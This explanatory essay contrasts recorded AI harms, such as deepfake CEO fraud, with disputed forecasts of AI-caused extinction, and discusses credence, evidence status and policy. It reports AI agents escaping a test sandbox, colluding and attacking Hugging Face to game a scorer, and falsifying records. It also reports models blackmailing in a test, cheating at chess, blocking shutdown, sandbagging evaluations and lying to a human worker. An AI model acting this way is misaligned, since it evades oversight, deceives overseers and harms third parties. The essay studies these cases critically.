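# Observed AI Risks and Disputed Forecasts of Catastrophe: How to Communicate the Uncertainty

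## Background: two kinds of claim about AI risk

Public discussion of the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) mixes reports of past harm with warnings of possible future harm. The news of autumn 2026 included both. Prosecutors say that three men used AI imitations of company chiefs to steal about $129 million. A senior researcher at Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, thinks it more than 10% likely that AI will kill all humans within the next decade.

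The fraud sentence comes from a criminal case. In an indictment that became public on 5 November 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged the three men with wire fraud, identity theft and money laundering. According to Help Net Security's *Trio accused of using deepfake CEOs and bogus lawyers to scam businesses* (2026), a caller would pose as the victim company's chief executive, using AI to mimic the executive's voice or image. The caller would then refer the employee to another member of the group, who posed as a lawyer at a large international firm and supplied the bank account. The charges are unproven, and the $129 million total is uncertain because the six thefts that prosecutors itemise add up to about $32 million, according to Biometric Update's *Deepfake CEOs, stolen lawyer identities fuel alleged $129M fraud*. Other cases show the same kind of harm. In 2024 a finance employee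 in Hong Kong sent criminals more than $25 million after a video call with people who appeared to be his colleagues. Fraudsters with a cloned voice later took €95 million from the Italian private bank Fideuram, according to Biometric Update's *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud*, which cites Reuters.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment means getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), wrote the extinction sentence in September 2026 in a public reply to Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned. In the same exchange, as quoted in NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*, he called the risk from present models low. He worries about superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, which he thinks could arise from systems that improve themselves.

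The two claims differ in their evidence, likelihood, timescale, severity and source. Investigators in the fraud case have payments, named victims and a handwritten script for the lawyer's calls, whereas Hubinger is reasoning about machines that nobody has built. The thefts either happened or did not, and the remaining uncertainty is how common such thefts are and will become. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is his own estimate of the chance of a single event that could happen at most once. The alleged scheme ran from July 2024 to February 2026, while Hubinger's decade runs to 2036. The largest itemised loss, $11.6 million, means a bad year for one company, whereas extinction would kill everyone. Prosecutors must prove their claim in court under rules of evidence, but no such procedure exists for Hubinger's claim. He knows current AI systems closely, but that knowledge carries less weight when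 the subject is a system that does not exist yet.

### Harm, risk and catastrophe

Harm is damage to people or to things they value, such as death, injury, financial loss or loss of privacy. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review that governments commissioned, defines risk as "the combination of the probability and severity of a harm". That is a sensible definition, but few people keep to it. *Risk* (Hansson, 2007), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes five technical uses of the word, and arguments about AI shift between most of them. In "Extinction is a risk of AI", the word means an unwanted event; in "AI is a risk", the cause of one; and in "The risk is 10%", a probability. Many risk analysts use it to mean the expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by some measure of severity. Decision theorists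 say a choice is made "under risk" only when the chooser can treat the probabilities as known, and "under uncertainty" when they are missing or incomplete.

Expected loss explains much of the interest in extinction, because even a small probability of it can outweigh many cases of fraud. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all eight billion people alive means eight million expected deaths, far more than any recorded harm from AI. If the probability is one in a million, the figure drops to eight thousand, and there are no past cases from which to judge which probability is closer to the truth.

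An observed risk involves a kind of harm that has already occurred and been recorded, such as fraud with cloned voices. A speculative risk involves a kind of harm that has not occurred but that people infer could occur, based on tests, trends or argument. A risk is speculative in this sense whether the inference is good or bad. For example, engineers who warn that a new bridge will collapse in a high wind may be right, but the risk is speculative until it does.

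A catastrophic outcome involves very large loss of life or lasting social collapse. Authors define the threshold differently, such as by a number of deaths or a share of the world's population, so a probability of "catastrophe" means little unless the reader knows which threshold was used. The term "existential catastrophe" is narrower and covers human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects or of control over its future. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be a catastrophe but not an existential one, since the survivors could rebuild. If AI systems held power that people could never take back, that would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

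Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", so the term does not imply that the loss is permanent. Based on research published before December 2025, they judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities to pose such a risk but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously.

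### Chance, ignorance and credence

Before anyone rolls an ordinary die, the probability of a six is one in six. Examining the die can't improve on that figure, because the uncertainty comes from the roll. This is called chance, or aleatory uncertainty (*alea* is Latin for a die).

Suppose a player can see only two faces of a die, a two and a three. The four hidden faces may carry the usual numbers, or a cheat may have painted a six on each of them. The answer is already fixed, not left to chance, and the player could learn it by turning the die over. This kind of uncertainty comes from ignorance and is called epistemic uncertainty.

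Suppose the player finds the honest die and the doctored die equally believable. The honest die lands on six one time in six, the doctored one four times in six. The player's probability for a six is then the average of the two:

½ × 1/6 + ½ × 4/6 = 5/12, or about 42%.

The 42% figure describes what the player knows, since neither die has a 42% chance of landing on six. Another player, who puts the probability of cheating at only one in ten, gets about 22% by the same arithmetic. Neither player has made a mistake, and their figures differ because they disagree about the hidden faces.

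A stated probability that AI will destroy humanity reflects missing knowledge far more than chance. Nobody knows what goals a superintelligent system would have, whether people could correct it, or whether anyone can build it at all. Research may answer some of these questions in advance, but nobody can measure the probability by repeating the event hundreds of times and counting the catastrophes.

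The statistician David Spiegelhalter makes the same distinction with a coin in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist*. Before he flips it, people readily say the probability of heads is 50–50. After he flips it, looks and covers it, he asks again. Most people hesitate before repeating "50–50", although no randomness remains, only their ignorance. Sometimes he uses a two-headed coin to show that even the first answer depended on trusting him. He concludes that a probability is a judgement, not an estimate of a true number in the world, except in a few cases such as dice, lottery balls and large collections of gas molecules. He admits that many people still disagree with him. Outcomes can still show that a judgement was bad, as they would for someone who was 99.9% certain that he could fly off his roof.

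A probability in this personal sense is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Philosophers such as Titelbaum, in *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, also call it a degree of confidence. In 1926 the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey linked degrees of belief to the gambles a person prefers. For example, someone who would pay up to $1 for a ticket worth $10 if it rains tomorrow has a credence of roughly 10% in rain. The figure is approximate because a dollar matters more to some people than to others. The method is hard to apply to human extinction because nobody would be alive to collect on a winning bet.

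Hubinger's "more than 10%" is a credence, a statement of how confident he is. Readers need his reasons to decide whether to share that confidence. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of many everyday risks. Hansson's example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is the failure rate of a machine part. Engineers can infer the rate for a familiar part from long and well-documented use, and may treat it as known. For a new type of part, they have only experts' estimates, which need continual updating. Fraud with AI is becoming more like the familiar part, but Bengio and colleagues say that while such crimes are well documented, data on how common and severe they are remain limited. Extinction by AI is like the new part, and the systems that might cause it are still being designed.

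### The dispute since 2023

On 30 May 2023, hundreds of AI experts and other public figures signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gives no probability or date, so a person who expected disaster within ten years and a person who thought it a remote possibility that deserved more study could both sign it.

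Critics said that company leaders who called their own product dangerous might be after publicity, or after regulation that suited them and shut out smaller rivals. Their longer-lasting complaint was that talk of extinction distracts politicians and the press from harm that AI is doing now, such as biased decisions about jobs and benefits, or wrongful arrests after faulty face recognition. Defenders of the warning replied that governments can deal with more than one danger at a time.

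Neither criticism bears on whether the warning is true, since a true warning can also profit a company and crowd out other news. The complaint about attention is a factual claim about readers and politicians, and it is strongest when the two causes compete for scarce resources such as parliamentary time or research money.

Governments acknowledged both concerns, at least on paper. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, they issued a declaration that singled out dangers at the "frontier" of AI, including misuse and problems of control. It also recognised effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. The summit mandated the *International AI Safety Report*, which first appeared in January 2025, with a second edition in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, and over 30 countries and international organisations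 nominated members of its advisory panel. The report is hard to dismiss as the work of one camp, because Bengio, who had signed the 2023 statement, chairs it, and the contributors include Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists known for their scepticism about extinction forecasts.

Bengio and colleagues cover both documented harms and uncertain but possibly severe ones, and they mark which are which. They write for policymakers facing what they call the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting before the evidence is in and waiting until it may be too late. The 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. The 2026 edition leaves these out to focus on risks that arise from the most capable systems, and they say this is because other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel, cover the broader concerns. This might not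 reassure critics who already thought that distant dangers were drawing attention away from present ones, although the 2026 edition still gives whole sections to fraud, cyberattacks and jobs.

The argument intensified again in September 2026. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* recounts how, in July, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) escaped a testing environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply followed, and the old suspicion about motive returned. Alex Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology, complained that only two opinions were reaching the public: that AI has a good chance of killing everyone, and that anyone who says so is doing marketing for the AI companies.

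Kantrowitz rejected the marketing theory because the warnings had led politicians to call for hearings and pauses, which could hurt OpenAI and Anthropic just as both were preparing to sell shares to the public. He allowed that speaking out can greatly help an individual's career, but added that this does not make the warnings false. He also called the risk of extinction "completely unquantifiable" and the percentages guesswork. He is right if he means that the percentages are not based on frequencies. But a credence does not have to be based on one, and people who refuse to put a number on a danger still have to decide how much to spend on preventing it. A better objection is that readers may mistake a percentage for a measurement.

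### Three questions to keep apart

Readers can ask of any claim about AI risk what the evidence is, how likely the outcome is, and when it could happen. Severity is part of defining the outcome, and the source of the claim matters mainly for deciding how much weight to give the evidence.

Good evidence and high probability do not necessarily go together. Astronomers have excellent evidence about large asteroid impacts, from craters and from counts of objects in the sky, and it shows that the probability of one in any given century is tiny. A person can also assign a 30% probability to something based on argument alone. Evidence for one claim may also barely support another. The $129 million case, if prosecutors prove it, is strong evidence that criminals can use AI to imitate executives, but it has almost no bearing on whether a superintelligent system would kill anyone.

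A probability is also incomplete without a time window. Any extinction that happens by 2036 has also happened by 2100, so a person's probability for the longer window can't be lower than for the shorter one. Someone who says 5% and someone who says 20% may hold the same view, if the first means the next ten years and the second means the rest of the century.

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and by when, are also a separate matter. One researcher may expect superintelligence within five years and think it will probably be safe, while another expects it in thirty years and thinks it will probably cause human extinction. If both were asked only about the next decade, the second researcher could well give the lower probability of extinction.

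## From recorded harm to conjecture: the kinds of evidence behind a risk claim

The kind of support behind a risk claim is its evidence status. Five kinds cover most of the debate about AI.

| Evidence status | What supports the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded harm | Documented cases in which the harm happened | Fraud with cloned voices; fake sexual images of real people |
| Real-world incident with limited harm | An event that resembles a feared one but did far less damage | AI agents breaking into Hugging Face |
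| Controlled test | Behaviour that researchers observed under conditions they set | An AI model blackmailing a fictional employee |
| Extrapolation | A measured trend, extended to a time or setting that nobody has measured | AI helping novices to make biological weapons |
| Argument about future systems | Reasoning about AI that nobody has built | Human extinction |

Many claims need several kinds of support, and such a claim generally has the status of the most conjectural step it requires. For example, the claim that AI fraud will double by 2030 needs recorded cases for the present level and extrapolation for the increase. It counts as an extrapolation because it would be wrong if the trend stopped, however well investigators have documented the past.

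### Recorded harm: fraud and fake sexual images

Showing that AI caused a harm requires evidence that the damage happened and that AI made a difference to it. Payment records and witnesses can usually confirm the damage, but AI's contribution is harder to show. Thieves were impersonating company executives by email long before they could clone a voice, and some victims of a cloned voice might have been fooled by an email too.

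Fake sexual images are a simpler case because they do harm even if everyone knows they are fake. People use AI tools to turn ordinary photographs of someone, usually a woman or girl, into realistic pornography without her consent.

Bengio and colleagues give several figures that measure different aspects of this abuse. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had made such images of them. This is the only one of the figures that estimates how many people become victims, and it misses those who never discover the images. About 15% of UK adults report having seen deepfake pornography (a deepfake is a realistic AI imitation of a real person), but that measures viewers, and thousands of people may have seen the same video. One study estimated that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic, but that share doesn't measure the number of victims.

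According to Bengio and colleagues, most evidence on harm from fake content, including fraud, comes from incident databases, which collect individual cases largely from press reports. Grey and Segerie (2025) report in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that the AI Incident Database contains more than 1,000 cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm.

Such counts can be wrong in both directions. Victims of fraud often stay silent out of embarrassment or fear of further harm, so the databases miss an unknown number of thefts. The count can also rise when harm does not, for example because newspapers take more interest in AI. In the OECD's database, the monthly number of incidents with AI-generated content has risen sharply since 2021, and part of that rise may come from better reporting. A raw count also gives a $25 million theft and a near miss the same weight. Incident databases are therefore good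 evidence that a kind of harm happens, but poor evidence of how often it happens or how fast it is growing.

### A real-world incident: the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks and had reduced their usual safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models bypassed the controls that cut them off from the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems.

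OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what the agents had done. Two were from METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and one was from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents joined even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

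The agents' motive is less certain than the events. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded from about 1,300 transcripts and the messages that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents had been trying to find a way to fool the scorer.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge limits to their investigation. They spent six days at OpenAI, and their remit excluded earlier incidents during training, the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems and the company's response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI's own technical report, in which the company admits that it missed several warning signs. Wijk and colleagues did not see that report before publication or check its claims. OpenAI could also remove non-public information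 from their text, although the investigators say they marked any important removal.

There was far too much evidence for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Some of the evidence was also unreliable, because the agents under investigation had falsified small parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

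Even so, the incident shows that AI agents can work together against their operator's intentions and break into an outside company's systems without being told to. It doesn't show how often this happens. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies and wants the companies to log them systematically. A log would give the number of incidents, but calculating a rate would also require the number of times agents ran without trouble.

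The incident is also weak evidence about the products most people use. The safeguards were lower than usual, and the model mainly responsible was one OpenAI used only internally. Many of the agents were also working on tasks that a flaw in the test had made impossible.

### A controlled test: simulated blackmail

In one test, Anthropic's researchers had an AI model play the assistant at a fictional company. They gave the model an objective and let it read emails showing that an employee who might block the objective was having an affair, and the model blackmailed the employee.

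A result like this shows that the model has the capability to produce the behaviour. It is less clear what it shows about propensity, the model's tendency to behave that way when nobody has set up the situation to produce it. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that it shows little. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. They criticise the design and want better experiments because they take the underlying risk seriously. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge in their supplementary material that the scenario closed off other ways of reaching the objective and put the model under strong pressure.

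Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in much of the research on "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend. They compare it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers recorded the most impressive signs, such as when the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, but did not calculate how often sensible combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then documented every interaction between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs. Similarly, the writer of a blackmail scenario may unconsciously prompt the model to blackmail.

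Research on scheming also relies heavily on anecdotes. In one widely repeated story, OpenAI's GPT-4 model hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to them to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model.

A menacing story can also make ordinary behaviour look sinister. In some experiments, researchers instruct a model to solve as many problems as it can and also to shut itself down, and the model sometimes blocks the shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to telling a model to recommend one dessert and then telling it that another is better. The model may waver between the two, but nobody would treat that as a threat to humanity.

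Summerfield and colleagues do accept some of the results, such as one study's finding that OpenAI's model o3 cheated at chess against a strong program. The model tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of its games. The researchers also counted certain unexpected moves by AI models as cheating, although a model might simply have played badly.

Their criticism is strong against any claim about how often models would blackmail real people, but weaker against the claim that a model can do it, since one clear case is enough to show that. The artificial setting doesn't make the blackmail result irrelevant either, because conditions that look contrived in an experiment can arise by accident in real work. Nobody wrote a story to tempt the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but their tasks were impossible to complete honestly, just as the blackmail scenario left no harmless way to reach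 the objective.

Tests can also make a model look safer than it is. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions.

### Extrapolation: help with biological weapons

AI models' scores on tests of biological knowledge have risen quickly. In one study, o3 outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This worry extrapolates from present scores to future ones, and from written answers to laboratory work.

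Researchers can use harmless tasks to test whether AI assistance helps people do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 involving 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with safety filters switched off, while the other 76 could use the internet without AI. Over eight weeks, both groups attempted tasks modelled on the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know which participants had used AI.

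Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but with so few successes, chance could easily have produced this difference. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of ratios compatible with the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut novices' success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

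The trial could not produce a more precise estimate because far fewer people succeeded than expected. In a companion study, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts) predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. Both figures were much too high, but the ratio between them, 2.25, lies inside the trial's interval, so the trial did not rule out an effect of that size.

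Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all the tasks to get a more sensitive estimate. They estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps, even when they did not finish. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

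The trial is evidence against inferring from a model's high test scores alone that it will make novices dangerous, at least for the models of mid-2025. It doesn't cover people with scientific training, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. Participants also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which might be the hardest part for a real attacker. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because models and people's skill in using them keep improving. The wider evidence is mixed, and Bengio and colleagues cite an earlier study in which AI without safeguards gave substantial help on harmless tasks that stood in for the steps of acquiring a biological weapon.

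### Argument about future systems: extinction

No recorded incident or test can show directly that AI will cause human extinction. The case for that risk is an argument about systems more capable than any that exist. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, two of the founders of computing, raised versions of this concern long before today's AI.

Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for a loss of control. AI systems must be able to undermine human control, they must tend to use that ability, and people must deploy them with enough access to do serious damage. For extinction to follow, the systems must also act in ways that kill everyone.

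Experiments can support individual steps in an argument for catastrophic risk. In one, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only while the coin stayed put. People who take the risk of extinction seriously think a similar error could occur in a system powerful enough to resist correction. Sceptics reply that AI will never develop the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time.

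To establish the claim, its supporters would have to show that every step holds for systems that nobody can yet examine. The coin experiment shows that training can produce the wrong goal, but not whether that goal would survive in a far more advanced system whose developers were looking for it. The argument also doesn't depend on the details of present models, so a chatbot's clumsy mistakes don't refute it and aren't evidence that a later system will be harmless.

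### Evidence, severity and date

People often sort AI risks into "near-term" and "long-term", as if a single scale covered everything that matters about them. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that researchers used these labels for four different things:

- **Capabilities:** whether the concern is about present AI or much more advanced AI.
- **Impacts:** whether the consequences come soon or far in the future.
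- **Certainty:** whether the issue is well understood or speculative.
- **Extremity:** how large the consequences are.

In Prunkl and Whittlestone's terms, evidence status is closest to certainty, severity is the same as extremity, and the date of a harm belongs under impacts. These dimensions can vary independently. For example, Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices from present algorithms could have lasting and irreversible effects on inequality, a concern that combines present capabilities with distant impacts. Biased decisions by algorithms are a recorded harm, but the claim that their effects will last for generations is an extrapolation.

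A biological attack could come soon and might not require AI much better than today's, but the evidence that AI would help a novice carry one out is still weak. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population. A biological attack could fall well below or far above that threshold, and the evidence about AI's part in it would be the same.

Confusing these dimensions leads people to argue against claims their opponents didn't make. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence, citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone point out that Bostrom's argument did not assume it would arrive soon. A distant date may be a reason to postpone work on a danger, but it doesn't show that the danger isn't real.

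The size of an impact and how speculative it is are separate dimensions, but they are not fully independent. Anyone studying the largest possible impacts will usually have to consider speculative ones, because harm on that scale has seldom or never happened.

### Claims that change status, and harms that may grow

The evidence for a risk claim can change quickly, so any description of that evidence should include a date. Using research published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues found no report of a real cyberattack that AI had carried out by itself from start to finish. In the closest case, which an AI developer reported in November 2025, attackers used its models for 80–90% of the work of an intrusion, while people made the critical decisions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without a person directing them. In about eight months, the claim that AI could conduct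 an attack by itself went from being an extrapolation to being supported by a real incident.

The July attack did not change the status of more ambitious claims. It did not show that criminals can use autonomous agents to cripple a country's hospitals, which would require a different purpose and much greater damage. It was also not a loss of control as Bengio and colleagues use the term, since the agents' activity largely died down within days. A broad label such as "AI out of control" covers both the July attack and the end of humanity, so evidence of one can easily be mistaken for evidence of the other.

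Better evidence can also weaken a claim. The claim that AI helps novices in the laboratory once relied mostly on test scores. A randomised trial, which is a stronger kind of evidence, has since found no clear benefit.

Other claims combine a recorded harm with a forecast of its growth. Fraud with cloned voices has happened, and there are reasons to expect more of it. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, people mistook cloned voices for the real speaker in 80% of cases. But any figure for losses in 2030 is a forecast, because losses also depend on how banks and companies respond. If they stopped accepting a voice or a face as proof of identity, even a perfect imitation would be much less useful to a thief.

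In the evidence that Bengio and colleagues reviewed, AI had no effect on overall employment, although demand for early-career workers was declining in some occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. Some economists expect new jobs to make up for the losses, while others expect automation to reduce employment and wages significantly. A writer who says "AI is destroying jobs" should specify whether they mean the small recorded effect or the large disputed forecast.

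### Does the scheme favour familiar harms?

Recorded harm such as fraud is at the top of the table and extinction is at the bottom, but this order doesn't mean that fraud matters more. A kind of harm leaves a good record when it happens often and its victims survive to report it, so extinction could never appear in an incident database. Anyone who acted only on recorded harm would ignore the risk of extinction even if its probability were 90%. Grey and Segerie add that nobody could learn from an existential catastrophe and do better next time, which is why some researchers want to prioritize preventing such outcomes even when they are unlikely.

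Prunkl and Whittlestone think that this tension between certainty and extremity may be a central cause of the split between people who work on present harms and people who work on advanced AI. They quote the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He asked how anyone could work productively on that problem when nobody had set foot there. Someone could agree with Ng that work done now would not help and still think the danger likely and severe.

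The objection is right about anyone who ranks the importance of risks by the kind of evidence behind them. Institutions often act without recorded harm, as when a drug regulator keeps a medicine off the market because of its effects on animals. The evidence dilemma arises because waiting can also do harm. But the severity of an outcome doesn't make the evidence for it any better, or people could strengthen a weak argument by imagining a worse disaster.

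## What missing evidence does and does not show

AI has not caused human extinction or any harm close to it in scale. Some people find this reassuring, and others answer that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Who is right depends on what people should have expected to see by now if the danger were real.

If a smoke alarm is working and silent, the kitchen is probably not on fire. An alarm with no battery would be silent either way, so its silence is not evidence about whether there is a fire.

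The reassuring argument about AI assumes that a real danger would probably have produced some sign by now, and that people have looked for such a sign and found none. If both premises are true, the danger becomes less likely, though seldom impossible.

The fact that humanity has not gone extinct is poor evidence for choosing between the forecasts. Even Hubinger called the risk from present models low, so both he and the sceptics expected humanity to survive to 2026. A better sign to look for is a smaller warning incident, such as AI agents seizing computers and resisting attempts to stop them.

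### A worked example

Suppose a person starts with a credence of 10% that advanced AI poses a grave danger. She thinks a warning incident would have had a 60% chance of happening by now if the danger is real, and a 20% chance if it isn't. All these numbers are invented. Her view then corresponds to 1,000 imaginary worlds, divided like this:

| | Danger is real | Danger is not real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
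| Warning incident | 60 | 180 | 240 |
| No incident | 40 | 720 | 760 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

If no incident has happened, she is in one of the 760 worlds in the second row. The danger is real in 40 of them, so her credence should fall to 40/760, or about 5%. If an incident has happened, her credence should rise to 60/240, or 25%. This way of revising a probability is called Bayes' rule.

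Now suppose she thinks warnings are rare, with a 10% chance of an incident if the danger is real and 5% if it isn't. Then 90 of the dangerous worlds and 855 of the safe ones have no incident. If she sees no incident, her credence is 90/945, or about 9.5%, which is barely changed because she expected no incident in either case.

If an incident would raise a forecaster's estimate of the risk of catastrophe, the absence of one has to lower it at least slightly. It is inconsistent to treat every incident as evidence of danger but years without incidents as no evidence at all. Sceptics make the opposite mistake if they count the years without incidents as evidence of safety and explain away each incident.

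People can also agree that an incident happened but disagree about what it shows. Someone who would be surprised to see AI agents break out of a badly built test if the technology were going to turn out safe should learn a lot from the Hugging Face intrusion. It should barely change the forecast of someone who expects such behaviour whether or not later systems will be dangerous.

### Why a quiet record can mislead

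A lack of published evidence does not show that people looked and found nothing, because those who saw something may not have disclosed it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant that threatened some of its users in 2023. Bing Chat could do no direct harm, but researchers wanted to know which decisions had led to its behaviour, and Microsoft never published a report on it.

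A safe record can also be weaker evidence than it seems. Casper and colleagues point to the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it was lost on its tenth in 1986. A shuttle with a 5% chance of disaster on every flight would still survive nine flights about 63% of the time. AI is harder to judge because each new model is in effect a new vehicle, so a year without a disaster is little evidence about the next model. Challenger's engineers already had safety warnings, but the run of successes helped them to neglect them.

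### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues argue that the evidence dilemma, the risk of acting too early or too late, arises because AI capabilities change quickly while researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about their effects on society. Measures that a government adopts too early may not work or may do harm, and they can become entrenched. More testing helps only partly, because pre-release tests don't reliably predict the risk in use. Bengio and colleagues think the dilemma is most acute where scientific understanding is most limited, and they don't recommend how to resolve it.

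The two mistakes may not be equally serious, because legislators can repeal a pointless reporting rule but nobody can reverse an existential catastrophe. That is a reason to act early if the danger is likely enough and the measure would reduce it. Without those two conditions, the same reasoning would justify any precaution against any imagined disaster. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* similarly objects that almost any sacrifice looks tolerable when weighed against human extinction.

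### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the most advanced models. He said the state's approach had to be based on empirical evidence. Several members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. They were right, but few people, even among those who feared later models, expected the models of 2024 to cause mass casualties. The lack of such evidence should therefore have changed few minds about later models.

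Casper and colleagues argue that demanding too much evidence before acting can make the evidence harder to get. Their argument depends on distinguishing substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive regulation. But they think it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner, because such rules produce the missing information.

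They list 15 measures of this kind, including registering the most advanced models with the government, having outsiders assess them, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the United States had only one of the 15 fully in place, while the European Union had nearly all of them at least in part.

They also warn that industries have used demands for evidence to protect themselves. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". These cases show that the demand can be abused, but they involve dangers that turned out to be real, so they can't show how often the same demand has stopped a mistaken rule.

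One of the articles they criticize was published in 2024 by Rishi Bommasani, a computer scientist at Stanford, and sixteen co-authors. Bommasani's group wanted risks to meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policy. Casper and colleagues object that five of the seventeen had company ties that the article did not disclose. That is a reason to read the article carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. The group has since disclosed such ties in print.

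Supporters of tying policy to evidence argue, in part, that the right measure is marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people could already do with a tool such as a search engine. If a model adds little to what a would-be bioterrorist can find online, checking the customers of companies that sell biological materials may protect people better than restricting the model. These checks would also work against attackers who never used AI.

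Bommasani's group acknowledges the history of tobacco. It wants governments to help produce evidence by encouraging tests before release, requiring disclosure and protecting outside researchers from legal threats. It also favours deciding in advance which findings would trigger which response. People who disagree about whether alarming evidence will appear could still agree on what to do if it does.

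The two sides therefore want many of the same process rules. Opponents worry that these rules would burden developers and lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this voluntarily, and that legislators would go further only if the new information persuaded them to. This is a good answer on disclosure, but it doesn't settle whether governments should adopt costly restrictions against a danger such as extinction, for which strong evidence might arrive too late.

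### Igniting the atmosphere

Evidence about a catastrophe doesn't have to come from incidents. In 1942, physicists on what became the Manhattan Project considered whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction around the planet. The physicists had no past cases and no safe way to test the idea.

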